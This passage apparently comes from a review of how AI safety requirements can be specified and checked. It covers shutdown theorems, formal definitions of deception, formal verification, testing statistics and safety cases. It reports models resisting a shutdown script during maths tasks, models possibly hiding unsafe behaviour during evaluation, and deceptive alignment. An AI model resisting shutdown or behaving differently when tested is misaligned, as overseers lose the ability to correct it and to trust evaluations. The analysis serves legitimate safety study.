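Thornley proved that the conditions conflict for a large class of agents. The agent in the proof can leave the button alone, in which case somebody presses it with probability g, or it can act to lower that probability to f or raise it to h. Thornley showed that the agent will reliably choose to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to follow when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference.

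The proof needs only preferences, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the agent values the unpressed outcome at 10 and the pressed outcome at 4, with f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9. The expected values are

prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

leave alone: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

press: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

If the two outcomes swap values, pressing the button is best. Leaving it alone is best only if the outcomes are worth the same, in which case all three options tie.

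Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between results that it values equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
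- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

A language model may not have stable preferences of this kind, since its choices can change with the wording of a prompt. If it doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply to it. The model could still interfere with the button, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions for interference.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority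 over everything else cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting the next task.

If a sentence in the prompt can stop a system from resisting shutdown, the resistance looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions than a settled preference for staying on. But the behavioural rule "shut down when ordered" counts the resistance as a violation either way. When a system's preferences are unclear, the rule is therefore more useful than the theory about agents that would break it.

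Thorstad mainly objects to how the theorem treats requests. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent that respects human wishes would not be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and evading it, and it could also take the request as evidence that continuing might be disastrous. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives some reason to doubt the second point. It models an AI that has the same payoffs as a rational human and finds that the AI may still avoid shutdown when neither has full information.

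A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the agent's behaviour in the situations training covered. A reward function gives each state a score, and the agent acts to maximise its reward. After training, the agent meets a new situation, where it can either shut down or move on to states that include one it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, and the scores of the shutdown state and the recurring state are swapped, shutting down is no longer the best choice for an agent that cares enough about future rewards. Given the theorem's assumption, an agent that accepts shutdown is therefore improbable when many recurring states are available.

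Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. How a system generalises to new cases depends on its network and how it was trained. The assumption is therefore a claim about design, although the theorem is about agents in general.

Researchers have also used the theory to choose what to train for. Thornley's result depends on the agent preferring the unpressed outcome or the pressed one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's later work, tried to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game longer. One of the researchers' two measures was

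Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, Neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when each is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum. An internal condition, the absence of certain preferences, had become a number that anyone could calculate from behaviour.

According to Thorstad, this requires a large sacrifice. An agent that is equally likely to play for two steps or five gives up the coins it could have collected in the longer game, however many there are. The measure also suits a game with a few fixed lengths better than a chatbot, whose conversations end whenever the user leaves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses gaps in an agent's preferences. It requires the agent's preferences between tasks to be independent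 of its preferences about being on or off.

*Human Control* (2023) defines the shutdown problem with fewer assumptions about the machine. Its model contains a first decision by the AI, a human response, a second decision by the AI, a variable for whether the AI has shut down, and the resulting value to the human. The AI solves the problem if the expected value to the human is not negative. This definition doesn't require the machine to have preferences, but somebody must put a value on the outcomes for the human. An AI counts as shut down only if all its subagents have stopped too, so a system can't qualify by stopping one part and leaving another running.

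### Definitions of deception

Some researchers define deception without reference to the system's reasons. *AI Deception* (2025) uses the term for behaviour that gives somebody false beliefs and serves the system's objectives, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a deceiver must mislead somebody while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

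In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition that keeps belief and intention but tries to define both through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it. A signaller S deceives a target T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

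An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that an agent caused an outcome intentionally if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The signaller's best policy is always to defend, and the target's best response to a defence is not to attack.

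When the signaller is weak, the target acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, but it would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller passes the test for intention because, if the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 points instead of 2. The third condition holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so under the definition it has no belief about its own strength. The definition can therefore count a system as deceptive without showing that it privately believes the truth, which *Lessons from a Chimp* requires.

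The definition doesn't mention a network, but to apply it an analyst needs a causal diagram of the situation, a utility for each agent, and an alternative policy for comparison. The agents must also be systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A signaller that recalculates its best policy meets this condition, but a table that always returns "defend" doesn't, because it would defend even if the target were certain not to attack. The two behave identically in the original game, so the definition distinguishes them only by what they would do in a modified one.

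Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent deception. The first removed any influence of the signaller on the target's decision during training. This produced an honest signaller in the war game, but in a second game, where the signaller could score only by informing the target, the signaller learned nothing. The second method compared each new policy with a known safe one and rejected the new one if it met the definition of deception. This worked in both games, but it required checking every possible game state, which may be impractical for anything much larger.

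Beliefs are harder to identify in language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also takes a functional view of belief, but points out that changing the context easily alters what a model seems to believe. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

A false statement may also have no strategy behind it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, although nothing in the system aims to mislead anyone. Nobody could distinguish a single such run from a strategic lie, but the difference is clear over many runs, because the system's reports don't depend on what it did.

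Shkolnikov proposes a test for language models that uses this fact. A model scores every candidate token before producing one. A tester compares the scores for admitting and denying a trade, both when the model traded and when it did not. If the model favours the false answer only when it has gains to protect, this is evidence that the advantage influences its answer. The test requires more information than the model's final words, but not necessarily access to its internals. When a model samples its answers, the scores determine how often each one appears, so a tester could estimate them by repeating the question.

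Some honesty requirements do not apply to every design. In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". A standard language model's state depends entirely on the text so far, so if the model always takes the highest-scoring token up to that point, its state after "DONE" is the same in every game. If it then samples its final answer and gives 7 in one game and 3 in another, it can't have chosen either number beforehand. "Tell the user which number you chose" is a reasonable requirement for a program that stores its choice in private memory, but this model has no earlier choice to report.

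### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems should come with a proof of safety, or at least a reliable limit on the probability of failure. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of the model's states. A verifier then produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the AI satisfies the specification.

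In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the world model belongs to the domain knowledge, K. The safety specification is closer to a requirement, R, than to a specification, S, because it describes outcomes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs. For example, it could confirm that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed, but not that the arm never injures anyone.

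The approach works regardless of how developers produced the AI or whether anyone can interpret it, as long as the verifier can show that the AI's outputs satisfy the specification. In one of the paper's examples, an agent screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification concerns dangerous sequences and the substances people could make from them, and either a neural network or a handwritten program could satisfy it.

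But the approach depends heavily on the system around the AI. Somebody must build a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, and a verifier that can check either the AI itself or, like a reference monitor, each of its outputs. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues also call for monitors that check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that keeps to a smaller set of safety rules if they don't. The office agent with direct access to the bank could qualify only if somebody managed to verify the AI itself.

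The verifier may also depend on the AI's design. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Ad hoc testing is level 1, while level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Some methods on the scale examine the AI's internal states, so they have to suit the type of AI even when the specification doesn't mention that type.

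Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

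Writing the specification may be the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. One version forbids advice that leads to harm. This requires a very detailed world model, because the same advice may help one person and injure another. Another version forbids advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. This requires less knowledge of the world but a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its internals. Both versions also require a definition of harm.

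Critics go further, arguing that a rule such as "never help terrorists spread a virus" is easy to understand, but that nobody knows how to write "help", "terrorist" or even "virus" as a condition on a program's inputs and outputs. Even for a much simpler idea such as "dog", nobody can write a formula that determines from a photograph's colour values whether it shows one. The best available substitute is a neural network trained to recognise dogs, but then the specification relies on the kind of component that the proof was supposed to make trustworthy.

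Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned components in a specification, for concepts that people can't define by hand. They also warn that a stand-in for a concept like harm may fail once an AI optimises for it, even if it works well in ordinary cases. Their more convincing answer is to start with narrower requirements, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. They add that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, although they can't state exactly what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian. These are good answers for hazards that people can describe physically, but they don't define "help".

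### Specifications in plain language

AI companies mostly avoid this problem by writing their specifications in ordinary language and training models to follow them. Dalrymple and colleagues assign level 2, on a scale from 0 to 7, to a natural-language specification that a black-box AI interprets. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is a specification of this type. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", but it is not mathematically formal.

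OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and the developer allow.

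The Spec contains all four kinds of alignment requirement. Firm safety boundaries limit outcomes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section that requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown attempts, and to make its actions legible. The model must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The honesty requirement includes being truthful about what the model knows and how uncertain it is, so checking it fully would require some account of what the model knows.

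None of this refers to the layout of a network, so OpenAI could keep the same text if it replaced transformers with something else. The Spec does assume a system that understands instructions in natural language and can tell whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user, so it would make little sense for a chess program.

The document also leaves a great deal to the model. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The Spec warns models against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. For example, if a user may later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise the possibility "when appropriate", but the decision remains the user's. Two models could both follow this guidance faithfully and still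 differ over when to speak up. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A requirement to have a certain character specifies no more about the network than a rule of action does. But it concerns the reasons behind conduct more directly, so it is harder to test from outside. It also leaves the model to judge what someone of good character would do in each case.

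### Design properties and safety desiderata

A requirement that an AI system be open to inspection can state a safety desideratum, meaning a quality people want, such as being interpretable, correctable or easy to supervise. It can instead prescribe a design property, meaning a feature developers can build in, such as being made of separate narrow tools, reasoning in ordinary language or keeping no hidden state between steps.

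A desideratum such as "make the agent interpretable" can apply to any kind of AI, but it gives developers little guidance on what to build. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list several features that can make an agent easier to interpret, including separate components, a restriction to concepts that people understand, and purpose-built tools for explaining the system. These features are much easier to put into a contract or check in a finished product, but they may make the system less capable or slower to develop.

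A system can have a design property and still lack the quality that people wanted from it. A company might require a person to approve every large payment, and the person might approve hundreds a day without understanding any of them. A model might reason in ordinary language but leave out what determined its answer, so its monitorability would be poor even though its reasoning was readable. Requiring a design property can also exclude a system that would have been safe. A ban on hidden state would rule out a recurrent network even if its developers had found a reliable way to read that state.

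The distinction is not always sharp. The requirement "The agent divides its work into steps that a person can follow" describes both a structure and a quality that somebody has to judge. A developer can guarantee that there are steps, but only a test with real readers can establish whether people can follow them.

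## What can be checked from outside the system

An office agent might handle every invoice correctly except on 29 February, when a date-handling fault makes it skip the approval check. The rule "never pay without approval" doesn't refer to dates or software, but a tester could run the agent thousands of times in March and find nothing wrong. A programmer who read the date routine might find the fault in minutes. The rule covers every input the agent could receive, and a tester can try only some of them. To draw conclusions about the rest, the tester needs a reason to think they resemble the ones already tried, and that reason usually comes from knowing how the system works.

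### What a clean test record is worth

Testing can still support a statistical conclusion. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

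(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a company tests its office agent with 3,000 large unapproved invoices and the agent pays none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If 5,000 such invoices arrive in a year, the test result is still compatible with five unauthorised payments. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

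The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of operation, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

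The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would therefore wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

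Redundancy does not solve the problem. If three separately written programs voted on each answer, and each were wrong once in a million runs independently of the others, two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and across a million test cases the versions failed together far more often than independent faults would explain. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together takes as much testing as the original problem did.

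Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after watching a program work. If the observer knows nothing else about the program and has seen it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure are even. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. The alternative is to start with a strong belief that the program is sound, which can come from knowledge of its design. But to have even odds of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the program will run that long without failure.

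According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more if engineers have examined how the system works and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. Without that knowledge of the design, the test results would not justify this expectation. A new aircraft type starts with a small fleet, which may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin with. The first year's experience then supports the second year's flights.

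Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, but some AI agents resemble it. For example, an agent may process a few large invoices a day for a company that can simulate thousands an hour. It may then be feasible to run enough trials, and the main doubts are about the assumptions behind the formula.

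### When tests stop predicting use

The rule of three applies only to independent trials. If testers produce 3,000 invoices by changing the names and sums in 30 templates, the agent may treat all the invoices from one template alike. The effective number of trials may then be closer to 30 than 3,000, and with 30 trials the bound is 10% rather than 0.1%. Running many copies of a model doesn't make its failures independent either, since a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make them all fail.

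The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. An attacker changes the environment on purpose. If one wording in a billion makes the agent pay, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. After an update, the test record still describes the old version. Even a repair to an ordinary program can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and retraining a neural network may change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

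Finally, the formula assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites evidence that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. Running more tests, even if the law requires them, cannot correct for this, because tests that a system can recognise measure only how it behaves when tested.

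### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification proves that a system satisfies a specification for every input the specification covers. The proof doesn't rely on representative test cases, and it holds even if the system can recognise a test. But a verifier has to analyse the program or network itself.

No verifier can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published this theorem in 1953.

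No procedure can check the invoice rule for every program. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would ever make an unapproved payment. For any program Q that cannot make payments, we could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then pays an unapproved invoice. The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such Q finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

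Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", or one that handles only a restricted class of programs. A simple neural network falls into such a class because it performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It always finishes, and a verifier can in principle work out everything it might do. An agent that can loop, store unlimited notes and run code it has written is a general program, so the theorem applies to it even if the model inside it is a fixed network.

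A very small network illustrates how verification works. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and adds them. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier first calculates an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the specification. It then splits the problem at x = 0. On either side, one unit outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. This proves the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. However, each unit may double the number of cases, so 100 units could produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Much of the work in practical tools therefore goes into finding tighter bounds, which reduce the number of splits needed.

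Verification researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool called α,β-CROWN came first of 13. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The problems included the following:

| Network's task | Parameters | What the specification requires |
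|---|---|---|
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | For given ranges of sensor readings, the estimate stays within an expected range |
| Predict efficient settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings break physical and engineering limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Classify photographs (VGG-16, a well-known image network) | 138 million | Small changes, to anything from one pixel to all 150,528, do not change the answer |
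| Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every colour value by at most 1/255 does not change the answer |

Researchers set these problems, and a tool may fail to solve some instances within the time limit. Even so, size is not the only obstacle, since the image network in the third row has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. To make verification manageable, the transformers' developers had to cut the number of layers to two or three and replace one standard component with another. These models classify only about 60% of images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger transformer.

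Other entrants simplified designs for the same reason. One type of database index uses a tree of small networks, where the first network's output determines which one runs next. Existing tools could not handle this switch easily, so the researchers trained a single larger network that did the same job and was easier to check. The requirement on prediction errors stayed the same.

The competition also included SobolBox, a tool that works entirely from outside the network. It makes no assumptions about the network's architecture and searches for inputs that violate the specification. Anyone can confirm a violation it finds by running the network. If it finds none, it may report that the specification holds, but its developer describes such reports as "high-confidence but unsound". Another tool, NNV, offers a statistical method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic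 guarantees.

The 2026 version of the competition's standard format added support for hyperproperties, which are conditions that relate several runs of the same network. Researchers can now state directly, for example, that a larger input must never lead to a smaller output. But all these specifications concern numbers, so they do not cover requirements such as honesty.

Proofs have limits too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a description of a product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. The competition's organisers met a version of this problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them. An input very close to the limit may therefore break the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. For agents, it may be more practical to verify the conventional software around the model,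 as Moon and Varshney do, and to make no claim about the model itself.

### Safety cases

Companies rarely have a proof that covers everything they want to claim. A safety case combines different types of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Narrower claims together support the main claim, and test results, proofs, design reviews and records of operation support the narrower claims. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

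Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, sketch a safety case for an advanced AI model. Its top claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, could apply to any design. The next level covers two hazards: the ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after release. The evidence concerns how particular developers trained, tested and monitored a particular model, so another company could keep the top claim but would have to replace most of the rest.

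In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI say that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. They accept Jackson's principle that requirements describe what a system should do and not how, but they want this knowledge as grounds for believing that the system meets its requirements.

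Because nobody can currently explain a large neural network in this detail, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating it as an untrusted black box and surrounding it with components that engineers understand. They call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". The program that checks the office agent's payments is one such component. The method works less well for self-driving cars, because a guard that has to recognise a pedestrian will probably need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a guard that differs from the main system, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. The experiment with 27 programs suggests that their mistakes may still not be independent.

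In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in writing safety cases. Their method requires writers to record "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and either refute them or accept them as remaining risks. Writers must also ask whether evidence for a claim would fit the opposite claim equally well. A clean test record is weak evidence by this standard if a deceptive model would have produced the same record.

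Feakins and colleagues direct a similar criticism at the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed since 2024. In many of these, the argument that a model is safe to release is that its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, point to the decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and tests are only one part of their argument.

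If this criticism is right, a safety case depends on how a system was trained as well as on its architecture. Two companies could use the same architecture and get identical test results, but one might have removed information about weapons from the training data while the other only trained the model to refuse questions about them. Their safety cases would differ because they would have different reasons for expecting safe behaviour in untested situations.

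The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's objection and reply that a good safety case is a way to gather evidence from the start of development. Their reply answers the objection only if somebody can stop a project when the evidence is poor.

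AI developers have nonetheless taken up safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Researchers at the institute have since drafted outline cases, including one based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks.

### The case for outside testing

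Defenders of outside testing argue that it is good enough for the many requirements that are much less strict than one failure in a billion hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that where measurement is possible, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that testing can confirm modest goals. Meeting a modest goal can be an improvement, for example where a surgical robot replaces a procedure in which people often make mistakes.

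AI agents can make such testing fairly cheap. If each trial takes ten seconds, the rule of three gives these times:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 11 months | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 950 years | 11 months |

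Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed the same trend in ordinary software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence depended more on how realistic the simulation was and how reliably testers could recognise a failure. They rejected a fixed numerical limit for all systems and advised engineers to prefer designs that make evidence easier to collect.

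Bloomfield and Rushby agree that everyday systems and critical systems need different methods. They consider testing alone insufficient only for "anything more than everyday risks", but add that small risks can become intolerable when a system operates at vast scale. A chatbot that gives harmful advice once in 10,000 conversations would do so 10,000 times a day if it held 100 million conversations daily.

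It can also be hard to know in advance how severe a failure will be, because the same model may draft a birthday message for one user and control a chemical plant for another. Navaie argues that the strength of the evidence should match the severity and irreversibility of the possible harm, and that no finite set of tests can fully assure a general-purpose system. Developers can make outside testing more adequate by limiting the harm that a failure could cause. Under British guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s, for example, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a company could cap its office agent's daily spending, but something other than the model under test would have to enforce the cap.

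## Evidence from ordinary software and its accidents

Software engineers have long held that properties such as security, reliability, speed and ease of modification, which they call "quality attributes", depend more on a program's structure than on the functions it performs. Two payment systems may offer the same functions, but when a server fails, one may lose a few seconds of work and the other a whole day's. If these properties come mainly from structure, a safety requirement that doesn't specify the structure may omit what matters most.

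### Quality attributes and scenarios

Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman defend the structural view in their textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*. They argue that designers could write a program as one undivided block if it only had to perform its functions, and that they divide it into parts to get other qualities. To survive the loss of a server, for example, a system needs a second server, a way to notice the failure and an up-to-date copy of the data, and programmers can't supply these by writing better individual lines. The three also accept that structure is not enough, since careless code can ruin a good design.

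Words like "secure" are too vague to test, so the textbook states each quality attribute as a scenario with six parts. For the office agent, a security scenario might look like this:

| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | A fraudster outside the company |
| Stimulus | The event | An email with a forged approval for 40,000 euros |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | A normal working day, with the finance director travelling |
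| Artifact | The part of the system that the event affects | The payment service |
| Response | What the system should do | Refuse the payment and alert the finance director |
| Response measure | How to judge the response | No money leaves, and the alert arrives within a minute |

The artifact is the only part of the scenario that refers to the system's design. An engineer who writes "the payment service" assumes that payments have their own service, which is untrue of an agent that holds the bank login itself. The textbook also allows the artifact to be the whole system, so the engineer could write "the office agent". That would make the scenario independent of the design, but the programmers would have to work out which part should refuse the payment. Either way, a scenario covers a single type of event, and even a long list covers only the attacks somebody has thought of.

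Bashar Nuseibeh's 2001 article *Weaving Together Requirements and Architectures* explains why requirements tend to include design decisions. In his "twin peaks" model, a team moves back and forth between requirements and architecture, adding detail to both, because a rough design often reveals that a requirement is expensive, ambiguous or incomplete. For example, once a designer proposes keeping copies of the approvals register in both Lisbon and Riga, the company has to decide what happens to a payment when the link between the cities fails.

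The company's answer might be "refuse any payment whose approval nobody can confirm", which doesn't mention servers or cities. Nuseibeh's model keeps the descriptions of the problem and the solution separate, although the team develops them together. It therefore describes how people discover requirements, and leaves open whether the finished wording has to refer to a design.

### What engineers write down

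For *Characterizing Architecturally Significant Requirements*, Chen, Babar and Nuseibeh (2013) interviewed 90 practitioners with a combined 1,448 years of experience in more than 500 organisations. Architecturally significant requirements are those with a measurable effect on a system's architecture. They are often vague, hidden inside other requirements, or neglected at first. A requirement is more likely to be significant if it is strict, affects many parts of the system, forces a trade-off or breaks an assumption behind the existing design. Architecturally significant requirements include some ordinary functional requirements but not all quality requirements.

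The interviews support the view that some requirements drive design, but they don't show how common such requirements are. This is because the study used grounded theory, which builds general categories from interview material.

For *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) collected 11 specifications from five companies, for products that included railway equipment and financial software. They took every requirement that the companies had labelled "non-functional", "quality" or with the name of a quality attribute, dropped those that were unclear or out of scope, and split compound ones. They then sorted the resulting 530 requirements by what each one describes.

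| What the requirement describes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour visible from outside | 51.5% | The system handles up to a set number of trains per line |
| Behaviour of internal parts or states | 23.2% | Critical components restart after a failure, where feasible |
| How the system is represented or built | 25.3% | The system runs on the operating system OS/2 |

Only 85 of the 530 requirements, or 16%, describe behaviour at the level of the architecture. The last row probably overstates how often companies prescribe an implementation, because it includes 68 requirements that cite a standard. Eckhardt and colleagues put them there because they could not consult the standards. Of the security requirements that don't cite a standard, 54% describe behaviour visible from outside, 39% describe internal behaviour and 7% describe how the system is built.

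These figures suggest that quality requirements are not usually about structure, though classifying them took a good deal of judgement. In a pilot study, independent raters agreed so rarely that the researchers revised their categories and did the final sorting as a pair. Small changes of wording can also change the category. "The system shall authenticate the user" counts as external behaviour, while "the system shall contain an authentication component" counts as architecture, although an engineer might write either to mean the same thing.

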